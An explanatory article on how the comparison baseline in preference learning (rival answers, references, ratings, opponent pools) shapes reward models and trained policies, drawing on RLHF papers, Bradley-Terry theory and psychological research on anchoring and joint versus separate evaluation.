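# How the choice of comparison baseline shapes what preference learning rewards

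## What is a comparison baseline, and where does it enter preference learning?

Preference learning trains AI models on judgments of their outputs. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as summarising a letter or calming a student before an exam. People look at several outputs and pick the ones they prefer, or another AI model picks for them, and training then makes similar outputs more likely. Developers apply the method to language models, which are programs that write text, after those models have learned from a large body of writing. They also use the same kind of judgment to rank finished models.

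A comparison baseline is whatever a judge measures an answer against. It may be a rival answer, a worked solution, or, if the judge sees neither, the judge's memory of good and bad answers. The same summary can look fine beside a clumsy rival and thin beside a good one, so the baseline may well affect what a model learns to produce. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the format of the judgments and on how training uses them.

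### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the usual procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. Second, they have the model write several answers to each of a set of prompts (the requests that users type), collect judgments of those answers, and use the judgments to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This third step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

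Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed this recipe to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For each reward-model prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Preference learning favoured comparisons over absolute scores early on, partly for a practical reason. In early trials, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they therefore had labellers pick the best of four texts. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, now uses a growing share of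 computing, and AI judges make many of the comparisons that people once made. In Lambert's account, preference judgments remain the tool for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

The comparison baseline enters at the second step. A labeller sees candidates side by side, but the finished reward model scores each answer alone, so any influence the rivals had is already built into its scores. One early result suggests that the source of the candidates can matter a good deal. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy to summarise Reddit posts using judgments only of texts from the original model, and another using judgments that continued to include texts from the policy as it changed. Labellers preferred the second policy 71% of the time. On the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, the two methods did about equally well. The experiment changed the candidates and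 their rivals together, so it does not isolate the effect of the rivals.

### One prompt, three answers, four ways of judging

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post with three summaries. In the post, a young man is nervous about a first date at the beach and wants tips. In his own summary, he writes that he is terrified and that the date comes after three years in a relationship. A model trained only by imitation mentioned the girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and his questions about what to bring and do. A model trained on human feedback included that this is his first date ever, that he is cycling to the beach, and that he is both nervous and excited.

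| Format | What the judge sees besides the post | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The imitation model's summary, always, and one other | A win or a loss against the imitation model |
| Head-to-head comparison | Any two of the three summaries | Which of the two is better |
| Rating | One summary | A number, say from 1 to 7 |
| Reference answer | One summary, plus the poster's own as the standard | A score for how well the summary meets the standard |

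The verdicts can differ. If a judge compares the feedback model's summary directly with the poster's own, the feedback summary may well win, since it mentions the cycling and makes plain that he has never been on a date. If the poster's summary is instead the reference answer, the cycling becomes an extra that the reference lacks, and the missing three years become an omission. With the imitation model as a fixed baseline, both of the other summaries might win, which would not show which of them is better. Ratings of 5 and 6 would separate them, if the judge used the scale in the same way both times.

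In their experiment, Stiennon and colleagues counted how often people preferred a model's summary to the poster's. They call the poster's summary a "reference", but it was a rival here, so readers can't tell from that term alone which role a text plays.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three formats for AI judges: pairwise comparison, grading of single answers, and grading with a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists these as the common formats. A fixed baseline is a pairwise comparison in which one side never changes, and it is attractive because it requires fewer comparisons. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but using one of them as the baseline for the rest requires only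 19.

A single procedure can also combine formats. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on a public site where users vote between anonymous models, gave a judge (GPT-4-Turbo) a reference answer and two candidate answers for each of 350 prompts. One candidate always came from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The reference answer was meant to help the judge recognise a good response, while the older model's answer was the baseline for the other candidate to beat.

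### From verdicts to scores

A pile of verdicts is not yet a reward. To turn one into the other, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the curve flattens towards 0 and 1 as the gap widens. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 102. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use an example to show how much the formula assumes. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability 0.778. The first two probabilities correspond to score gaps of 0.405 and 0.847, which add up to 1.253, and the formula converts that sum to 0.778.

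Fitting a reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For a single pair with winner w and loser l, training lowers −log P(w beats l). In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley-Terry formula for this probability from one set of assumptions about judges. Each answer has a true score, each judge adds a personal bias to each score, and the difference between a judge's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement between judges is noise around true scores that are the same for everyone.

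Sun and colleagues also contrast the formula's use in the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with its use in reward models. The leaderboard had about 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model's score rested on thousands of direct results. A reward model typically gets one comparison per answer and must predict scores for answers that no judge has seen. Most of the rewards in training are therefore extrapolated from comparisons between other texts.

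### Win rates, and what can go wrong with them

The commonest summary of comparison data is the win rate, the share of comparisons that an output or model wins against a stated baseline. In symbols, for a policy π and an opponent μ,

win rate = E[P(y beats z | x)], with prompt x, answer y drawn from π and answer z drawn from μ.

Zhang and Ranganath call μ the "anchor" distribution, which is distinct from the psychological effect called anchoring. Stiennon and colleagues reported that summaries from a model trained on feedback were preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size.

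A win rate means little without its opponent, and a win rate against one opponent does not convert cleanly into a win rate against another. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with a 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the range. InstructGPT won 73.4% of these comparisons, and a model trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, won 29.8%. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. When labellers compared the two directly, it won 78%, about nine points less. This gap does not refute the formula for single answers, because the win rates are averages over many prompts and the formula is nonlinear, so it can hold for each prompt without holding for the averages.

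Three problems recur with all the formats. The first is drift, an unintended change over time in what is rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the last two steps of the pipeline, gathering new comparisons on the current best policy. The competing responses then change from round to round, so a win in the fifth round may not mean the same thing as a win in the first.

Inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in the quality they are meant to measure. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries. After they corrected for length, the models' advantage over the human-written summaries shrank by about five points, though the larger model's summaries were still preferred roughly 65% of the time. Those five points are inflation if readers gain nothing from the extra words.

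A blind spot is a difference in quality that a format cannot record, no matter how much data anyone collects. The Bradley-Terry formula has one, because its win probabilities don't change if every candidate gets better or worse by the same amount.

### Two other things called a baseline

Papers on preference learning use "baseline" and "reference" for two further objects, and neither is something that a judge compares answers with.

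The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training charges the policy for moving away from it, so that the full reward for answer y to prompt x becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the price. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 of its reward. No judge looks at the reference policy's answers for this purpose. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps outputs close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. Lambert reports that many developers now switch it off when they train models on checkable reasoning problems.

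The remaining "baseline" is a number subtracted from rewards to reduce noise. Policy-gradient methods sample some answers and push up the probability of each in proportion to its reward. If all rewards lie between 90 and 100, every sampled answer gets a hard push upwards, and the luck of the sample swamps the differences that matter. Subtracting 95 first removes most of that noise. It does so without changing the direction of training on average, as long as the number b does not depend on the sampled answer:

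E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x)

= b ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the policy does, so an equal push on all of them cancels out.

Changing the opponent can change the gap between two answers' rewards when the reward is a nonlinear function of the score difference. Take two answers with scores 1 and 2, and let the reward be the probability of winning. Against an opponent with score 0, they win 73% and 88% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Against an opponent with score 2, they win 27% and 50% of the time, a gap of 23 points. Subtracting the opponent's score would leave a gap of 1 in both cases. If training weighs the gap in win probability against a penalty for leaving the reference policy, changing the opponent can produce a different policy. Zhang and Ranganath show that different opponents give different best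 policies in general, though not if judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the objective has no other terms. They also show that the opponent doesn't matter if the reward is the log-odds of winning, because the log-odds are r_A − r_B, which again only subtracts the opponent's score. All this assumes that the underlying scores stay fixed, but they can change if a different opponent leads the judge to notice different things in the same answer.

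Some current algorithms sample a group of answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Lambert shows that this matches, up to a constant factor, subtracting the average of the other answers, which is harmless. But the popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the signal by about 3 for a prompt that the model gets right once in eight tries, and by 2 for a prompt that it gets right half the time.

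### Where early reward models put zero

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the builders of early reward models had to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs, to keep the scale steady across training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations, on the grounds that a shift does not change the loss. Under that convention, a positive reward means the reward model estimates that an answer is better than the average human-written one. This estimate is imprecise for any single prompt because labellers only compared answers to the same prompt. Strictly, each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary constant, which one overall shift cannot determine.

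By the algebra above, the shift doesn't affect the expected gradient. Rescaling does, because it changes the size of rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The zero point matters once developers combine these rewards with a fixed value on the same scale. Lambert describes a common practice of giving a fixed penalty to answers that reach the length limit before finishing. A penalty of −1 discourages overlong answers if finished answers usually score around 3, but encourages them if finished answers usually score around −4.

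## Do people judge an answer differently alone than beside another?

Reward scores have no fixed zero, and this may start with the people who supply the judgments. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people struggle to say how good a single thing is, and that they sometimes prefer one option when they see each alone but the other when they see both together. Nearly all of this research concerns quantities, prices and consumer goods, not text. It is still relevant to preference learning, because judges who rate a single answer must decide how good it is, whereas judges who compare two answers only have to decide how they differ in quality.

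### The pull of a first number

Anchoring is the effect in which a number or example that people see first pulls their later judgments towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

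People can also supply the first number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. For students who saw the same product in ascending order, the median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upwards by too little.

The effect replicates very well on factual questions. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested four of them in 36 samples, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Every sample showed the effect on every question, and the groups shown high and low numbers differed by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations. The same project repeated an older experiment, closer to a rating scale, in which people reported how much television they watched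 each day. One group's options ranged from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. The other group's lowest option was two and a half hours or less, and the rest covered longer times. Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. People seem to have read the options as information about what is normal, so a scale can itself act as a comparison baseline.

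Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after they allowed for publication bias. But the effects varied widely between studies, and were smaller or absent for numbers people happened to see and for random numbers, which fits poorly with the wheel-of-fortune result. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 people, likewise reports weaker effects for numbers that carry less information about the answer, and also among people who felt they knew the subject.

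A plainly irrelevant number may therefore have little influence on an expert judge, but the answers a rater has just scored may have more, because they look like relevant evidence of what a normal answer is.

### Arbitrary levels, orderly differences

Judging an answer is often like saying how much you want something, because there may be no correct value to find. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random draw could make either answer binding. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth.

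The relative prices varied far less. More than 95% of the students valued a cordless keyboard above a cordless trackball. The bottom fifth offered $16.09 for the keyboard and $8.64 for the trackball on average, and the top fifth offered $55.64 and $26.18, so a keyboard was worth about 1.9 trackballs to one group and 2.1 to the other. If the first number multiplies all of a person's prices by the same factor, it adds the same constant to each price on a logarithmic scale, like a shift in Bradley-Terry scores. The constant cancels when one person compares two products, but not when somebody pools one student's $26 price for the trackball with another's $16 price for the keyboard as though both came from one scale.

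Ariely and colleagues then switched to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and let people hear it before they said how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. In one version, 90 students first considered a hypothetical payment whose amount was set by their social security digits. Those with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average, against $3.55 for those with low numbers. Afterwards the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The digits had no detectable effect on this ranking, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 90.

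The order of the noises also mattered. Students who heard a 100-second noise first asked for $3.78, while those who heard a 600-second noise first asked for $5.16, only $1.38 more for a noise six times as long. By the third noise, both groups had earlier noises to compare with. The first group now asked for $7.15 for 600 seconds and the second asked for $2.01 for 100 seconds, a difference of $5.14.

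Letting judges see each other's verdicts may not help much. In a further experiment, students bid for the noise in groups of six to eight, with all the bids shown on a board. Bids within each group drew closer over nine rounds, but groups first asked about 10 cents did not converge with groups first asked about one dollar. Agreement among raters who trained together is therefore weak evidence that there is a good reason for the level of their scores.

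Other researchers have tried to replicate these results, with mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), used random numbers from a computer and found no significant effect for any of six products. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (2020), had 316 people set the first price for a bottle of wine by rolling a die. People with high rolls then asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a gap that chance could easily produce. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), ran new versions with 392 students and found clear effects, near the middle of the earlier range in size. They could not trace the disagreement to differences in procedure. When other researchers reran one of the noise experiments,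 they found an effect about half the original size, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods.

A threefold effect is probably much too high as a general estimate. But the argument for comparisons still holds if the effect is smaller, because even modest differences in how high judges rate overall will add noise when their ratings are pooled.

### The two dictionaries

Putting two options side by side can reverse their order, which a shift in level does not do. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors in a second-hand bookshop, planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary.

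| | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

One group of students saw both dictionaries and put a price on each. Two other groups saw one each and believed the shop had no other. Students who saw both offered more for B, but among those who saw only one, the students who saw A offered more. The evidence for this last difference was weak (p = 0.1), but the evidence that the two ways of judging gave different results was strong (p < 0.001). Everyone answered in dollars, so the type of answer can't explain the reversal.

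Hsee's explanation is that people cannot tell how good some attributes are without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose an intact cover is worth 3 points and either number of entries, seen alone, gets 5 because the buyer can't tell whether it is high or low. Then A scores 8 and B scores 5. Side by side, the buyer can compare the numbers of entries and might give them 4 and 9 points instead, so A scores 7 and B scores 9. The order can reverse even if the buyer cares about entries as much as before, because they can now see the difference.

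Hsee tested a prediction of this explanation on 112 students hiring an imaginary programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a computer language called KY. The other had a 3.0 and had written 70. Students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant (3.7 against 2.1 on a four-point scale). As predicted, students offered a higher salary to the candidate with the high grades when they saw only one candidate, and a slightly higher salary to the more experienced one when they saw both. Hsee could also make such reversals appear or disappear by changing how easy an attribute was to evaluate.

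Two gambling experiments suggest that whether people see options separately or together can affect their judgments more than the type of answer they are asked to give. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people preferred high-variance gambles when they evaluated them separately and low-variance gambles when they evaluated them together. This held both when they chose a gamble to play and when they set a minimum selling price.

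When people judge options separately, they can even favour the one that offers less. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one dinner set at a time rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with those same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. They were surely right, since its owner can throw the broken pieces away.

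### Differences that fade when the rival is gone

Comparison may not always bring people closer to the truth. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people choose between options side by side but then live with only one of them. A buyer comparing houses of 3,000 and 4,000 square feet sees a large difference. Once they live in the larger house, they no longer have the smaller one to compare it with, and the extra space may add little to their happiness. An hour's drive to work, though, would still bother them every day.

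In their theory, people who see a single value can tell roughly whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. Their evaluation therefore jumps at some reference point and is nearly flat on either side. When people see a second value as well, their evaluation changes more steeply almost everywhere. Comparison should then exaggerate differences of degree (a bigger house or a higher salary) but not differences between good and bad.

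To test this, Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine that they were selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group considered sales of 0, 80, 160 and 240 copies together and predicted their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9, giving averages of 1.66, 3.34, 6.26 and 8.54. Other groups each considered only one of these cases. Those who imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 copies gave averages of 7.14, 7.57 and 7.86, which were statistically indistinguishable. Predicted happiness was more than five points higher for 240 copies than for 80 when students considered the cases together, but less than one point higher when they considered only one.

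Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), replicated the poem-book result and repeated a second experiment from the original paper, one that used real experiences. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed. The mixed outcome matters because ratings of imagined happiness on a nine-point scale could have another explanation, from older research on how people use scales.

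### Are ratings comparisons too?

A person who sees only one option still compares it with something, which Hsee and Zhang describe in a footnote as a natural zero or an implicit norm. They also treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. Several psychologists have tried to work out where the implicit norm comes from.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the 1960s, says that a rating depends on where an item falls within the set of items that the judge has in mind. It averages two quantities. One is the item's position between the lowest and highest values in the set, and the other is its rank, with both running from 0 to 1:

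J = w · (x − min) / (max − min) + (1 − w) · (rank − 1) / (N − 1),

where x is the item's value, N is the number of items, rank counts up from the lowest, and w is the weight on the first quantity. Take an answer that makes 6 correct points. In a batch whose other answers make 2, 3, 4 and 10, it is halfway up the range and fourth of five in rank. With w = 0.5, J is 0.625, which corresponds to 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the other answers make 2, 8, 9 and 10 points, it is still halfway up the range but only second from the bottom, and its rating drops to 3.25. Nothing about the answer has changed.

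The formula also fits the poem book surprisingly well. Sales of 0, 80, 160 and 240 are evenly spaced, so w drops out, and the predicted ratings on the nine-point scale are 1, 3.67, 6.33 and 9. The students' averages were 1.66, 3.34, 6.26 and 8.54. They may have been spreading four cases over the scale they were given rather than mispredicting their feelings. If so, the experiment is better evidence about how people rate cases in a batch than about happiness.

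Donald Laming, writing in the 1990s and 2000s, took a stronger position. He argued that there is no absolute judgment at all: people compare each thing with another, often the one just before it, and the comparison yields little more than "greater", "less" or "about the same". Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in 2005. They modelled a task in which people hear one of, say, ten tones and must give its number, after which the experimenter reveals the correct one. People are bad at this, even with tones that they can easily tell apart when they hear two in a row. In the model they keep no lasting memory of how each tone sounds. Leaving out random error and some interference from earlier tones, their response is

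new response = correct number of the last tone + perceived difference / size of one step.

Scott Brown and colleagues proposed a rival to the strong version in 2008, a model in which people do hold the two ends of the range in memory. People who rate text also usually never learn a "correct" score for the previous answer, so under the strong version they would have to rely on their own last rating, errors included. On either account, a rating is a comparison with an unrecorded baseline, whereas in a head-to-head comparison a researcher can look up the other answer.

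### The effect of an inferior third option

Recording the rival may not be enough if the judge also saw other candidates. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose among cars, restaurants, beers and other goods. In each case two options involved a trade-off, such as quality against price. They then added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone chose the third option, but the one that was clearly better than it became more popular.

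This violates the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, in which

P(A from A, B, C) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)).

Adding C makes the denominator larger, so A's share can only fall, and the ratio of A's share to B's must stay the same. In the experiment, however, A's share rose. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that this effect appeared reliably when numbers described the options, but mostly failed to appear when people looked at pictures or experienced the options directly. Text is closer to the second case, since answers don't come with scores for accuracy and clarity. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that extra options can also disturb the reversals that Hsee studied.

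There is still some reason for concern. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several answers at a time, but its reward model learned from separate pairs. Suppose answer A is thorough, B is brief, and C is as long as A but full of repetition. If C makes A look better, the labeller may rank A above B because of C, but the reward model learns from that pair without C.

### From dictionaries to text

In text, the closest equivalent of a torn cover is probably a spelling mistake, a rude tone or a messy layout, which any reader can notice without seeing a second answer. Omissions are more like the number of entries, because a reader may not notice that a summary leaves out an important fact until they see another summary that includes it. Hsee's hypothesis therefore predicts that people will give more weight to polish when they rate one answer alone, and more to coverage and visible quantities such as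 length when they compare two. This prediction extrapolates from experiments on dictionaries, so direct experiments on AI outputs should count for more.

Two differences from the laboratory make the extrapolation less certain. First, each person in Hsee's separate condition judged a single option, but a professional rater may score hundreds of answers and will build up a norm from them. Such a rater might know quite well how much detail a good answer contains, so much of the difference between the formats could vanish. But the norm could also depend on which batch of answers the rater happened to get. Second, a rater can check parts of a text. Whether a date is right doesn't depend on the other answer, although a conflicting date might prompt the rater to look it up.

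Neither separate ratings nor head-to-head judgments are neutral, and which better predicts a user's interest depends partly on how many answers the user will see. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story usually gets only one. If judges comparing two stories preferred one because it was slightly more vivid, the user might never notice the difference, so separate ratings could better predict their enjoyment. A writer who asks for five slogans and picks one is comparing them, so head-to-head judgments are closer to what the writer will do.

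This rule works for differences that matter only when people notice them. But the 20,000-entry dictionary is more useful to its owner when they look up a rare word, even if they never knew a smaller one existed. Likewise, a patient who reads a single answer about a medicine cannot see that it leaves out a dangerous interaction, and might rate it highly. A judge who also sees a fuller answer is more likely to catch the omission, so the comparison serves the patient better even though the patient will see only one answer.

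However, the dinner set also shows that the larger answer should not always win. The set's owner can discard the broken pieces, but a reader can discard false sentences only if they recognise them. A judge who marks down an answer with seven extra facts because it also has three errors may be right.

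## If judges are consistent, does the choice of opponent matter?

Suppose the judges have none of these quirks, so that every answer has a fixed score that all judges share, the rival answer never changes how a judge sees it, and verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The best answer to a prompt then stays the best whichever answer it is compared with. But the baseline can still determine which of two imperfect policies comes out ahead and how far training moves a policy. It can also affect the scores, through the way developers choose pairs.

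### What comparisons can measure

Zhang and Ranganath first asked which ways of scoring a policy can be justified by comparison data alone. They imposed two conditions. The first covers the simplest case, with one prompt, a policy that always gives the same answer and a baseline that always gives the same rival answer. The policy's value must then depend only on the probability that the judge prefers its answer, and must rise with that probability. The second condition is that if a policy acts like policy 1 30% of the time and like policy 2 the rest of the time, its value must be 0.3 times the value of policy 1 plus 0.7 times the value of policy 2. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baseline answers.

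Only one family of measures meets both conditions:

value = E[h(P(y beats z | x))],

where h is any strictly increasing function and x, y and z are the prompt, the policy's answer and the baseline's answer. The proof is short. The first condition settles the value for each single combination of prompt, answer and rival. The second makes the value of anything more complicated an average of these, weighted by how often each combination occurs. If h leaves probabilities as they are, the value is the ordinary win rate.

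This rules out some common measures, such as how often a model ranks recorded pairs correctly. A model could do well on that test while mostly writing bad answers that aren't in any of the pairs.

If the second condition is questionable, though, so is the theorem. A hospital might care more about a policy's win rate on its worst prompts than its average win rate, and the condition excludes any such measure. Someone who accepts both conditions still has to choose a baseline and a function h.

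### Why the best answer stays the best

Under Bradley-Terry, neither the baseline nor h affects which policy is best, provided that the policy can give any answer. The probability that y beats z rises with y's score for every z, so swapping an answer for a higher-scoring one improves a policy's win rate against any baseline. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer therefore has the highest win rate against every baseline, and it remains best for every increasing h.

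Ordinary reward training has a stronger guarantee, because it corresponds to one particular h, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). These only subtract the rival's score, so averaging over rivals gives

E_z[log-odds that y beats z] = r(y) − E_z[r(z)].

The last term is the same for every y. Suppose half the rivals score 0 and half score 4. An answer that scores 2 has log-odds of 2 and −2 against them, which average 0, while an answer that scores 3 has log-odds of 3 and −1, which average 1. The averages differ by 1, as do the scores, and any other mix of rivals would give the same difference. A developer who maximises average reward is therefore maximising a log-odds win rate against every baseline at once, and needs no rival answers during training. This still holds with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

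### Using the win probability itself

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that log-odds put too much weight on wins that are already nearly certain. Raising a win probability from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. If one answer always beats another, the log-odds are infinite, and the best policy drops the loser entirely, however large the penalty. Small samples can easily make a preference look this certain. If judges prefer an answer with probability 0.8, three of them will all choose it about half the time. A separately trained reward model reduces the problem, because in practice its scores stay finite.

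Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the plain win probability. It maximises

E[P(y beats z | x)] − β · E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the rival z comes from a stated distribution μ and the second term is the usual charge for moving away from the reference policy. Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, where A always beats B. Let the reference policy and the rivals each be half A and half B. An answer ties with itself, so A's average win probability is 75% and B's is 25%. The best policy then gives A 62% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 0.1. With log-odds it would give A every time, whatever the value of β.

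The drawback is that the result now depends on the baseline. This is easy to overlook, since IPO doesn't sample opponents during training either. It uses recorded pairs, in which both answers came from μ. For each pair, it trains the policy to favour the winner over the loser by 1/(2β) more than the reference policy does, on a logarithmic scale. Whoever chooses the dataset therefore also chooses the pool of opponents, perhaps without noticing.

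### A safe policy against a gamble

Few real policies can give the best answer every time. Suppose two programming assistants are fixing the same bug. One always writes a modest patch that scores 2. The other attempts an ambitious rewrite that works 40% of the time, scoring 5 if it works and −1 if it doesn't.

| | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 2 | 1.4 |
| Win rate against a baseline of 0 | 88% | 56% |
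| Win rate against a baseline of 4 | 12% | 30% |

The safe policy has the higher average reward against either baseline, but the risky policy has the higher win rate once the baseline scores above about 2.45. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an unrestricted policy would write the successful rewrite every time. The risky policy can't do that because it doesn't know beforehand which rewrites will work.

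The shape of the logistic curve explains the switch. Against a baseline of 0, a score of 2 already wins most comparisons, so rising to 5 adds little to the win rate, while falling to −1 lowers it a lot. Against a baseline of 4, a score of 2 wins only 12% of the time, so falling to −1 lowers the win rate by 11 percentage points, while rising to 5 raises it by 61.

Decision theorists knew this connection long before anyone trained language models on preferences. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that the expected utility of a lottery can be read as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* puts the same idea in terms of an uncertain target T, with the utility of an outcome x equal to the probability that x meets the target:

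U(x) = P(x ≥ T).

Under Bradley-Terry, the target a response must beat is the baseline's score plus logistic noise. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing an attitude to risk, and a hard target encourages gambles. This result requires the target to be independent of the response being judged, a condition Castagnoli and LiCalzi make explicit in *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (2006). The assumption is reasonable for a single prompt, where the two models write their answers separately.

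Average reward may still weigh risk wrongly, because Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably judges prefer one answer to another, which may have little to do with how much good an answer does. If the failed rewrite deletes a customer's data, a score of −1 is far too high. But if the programmer can run the tests and throw away failures, the gamble may be worth taking.

A varied pool of opponents reduces this problem. If half the opponents score 0 and half score 4, the safe policy wins 50% of comparisons and the risky one 43%, so win rate ranks them in the same order as average reward. More generally, if the opponents' scores are spread evenly over a range much wider than the policy's own, win rate rises almost linearly with score and ranks policies much as average reward does.

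### How a penalty turns gaps into behaviour

A baseline can affect training even when it leaves the order of answers alone. Write g(y) for the average of h(P(y beats z)) over the rivals. With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the best policy must give every answer the same value after the charge, because otherwise it could gain by moving some probability to the answer with the higher value. Solving for the policy gives

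π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(g(y) / β).

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive this formula, as do Zhang and Ranganath. The gap in g goes into an exponential, so its size matters a great deal.

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 4, the better answer's win rate against a baseline that scores 0 is only 0.10 higher, because both answers usually win. Against a baseline that scores 3, it is 0.46 higher. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the better answer 1% of the time and the worse one 99%, training would raise the better answer's share to 2.7% with the weaker baseline and 51% with the stronger one.

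Lowering β could make up the difference for this pair, but not for every pair at once. An improvement from −1 to 1 is worth 0.46 against the baseline of 0 and 0.10 against the baseline of 3. For an improvement from 2 to 4, these figures are reversed. The weak baseline therefore mostly rewards fixing bad answers, while the stronger one mostly rewards refining good ones. With log-odds, both improvements are worth 2 against either baseline.

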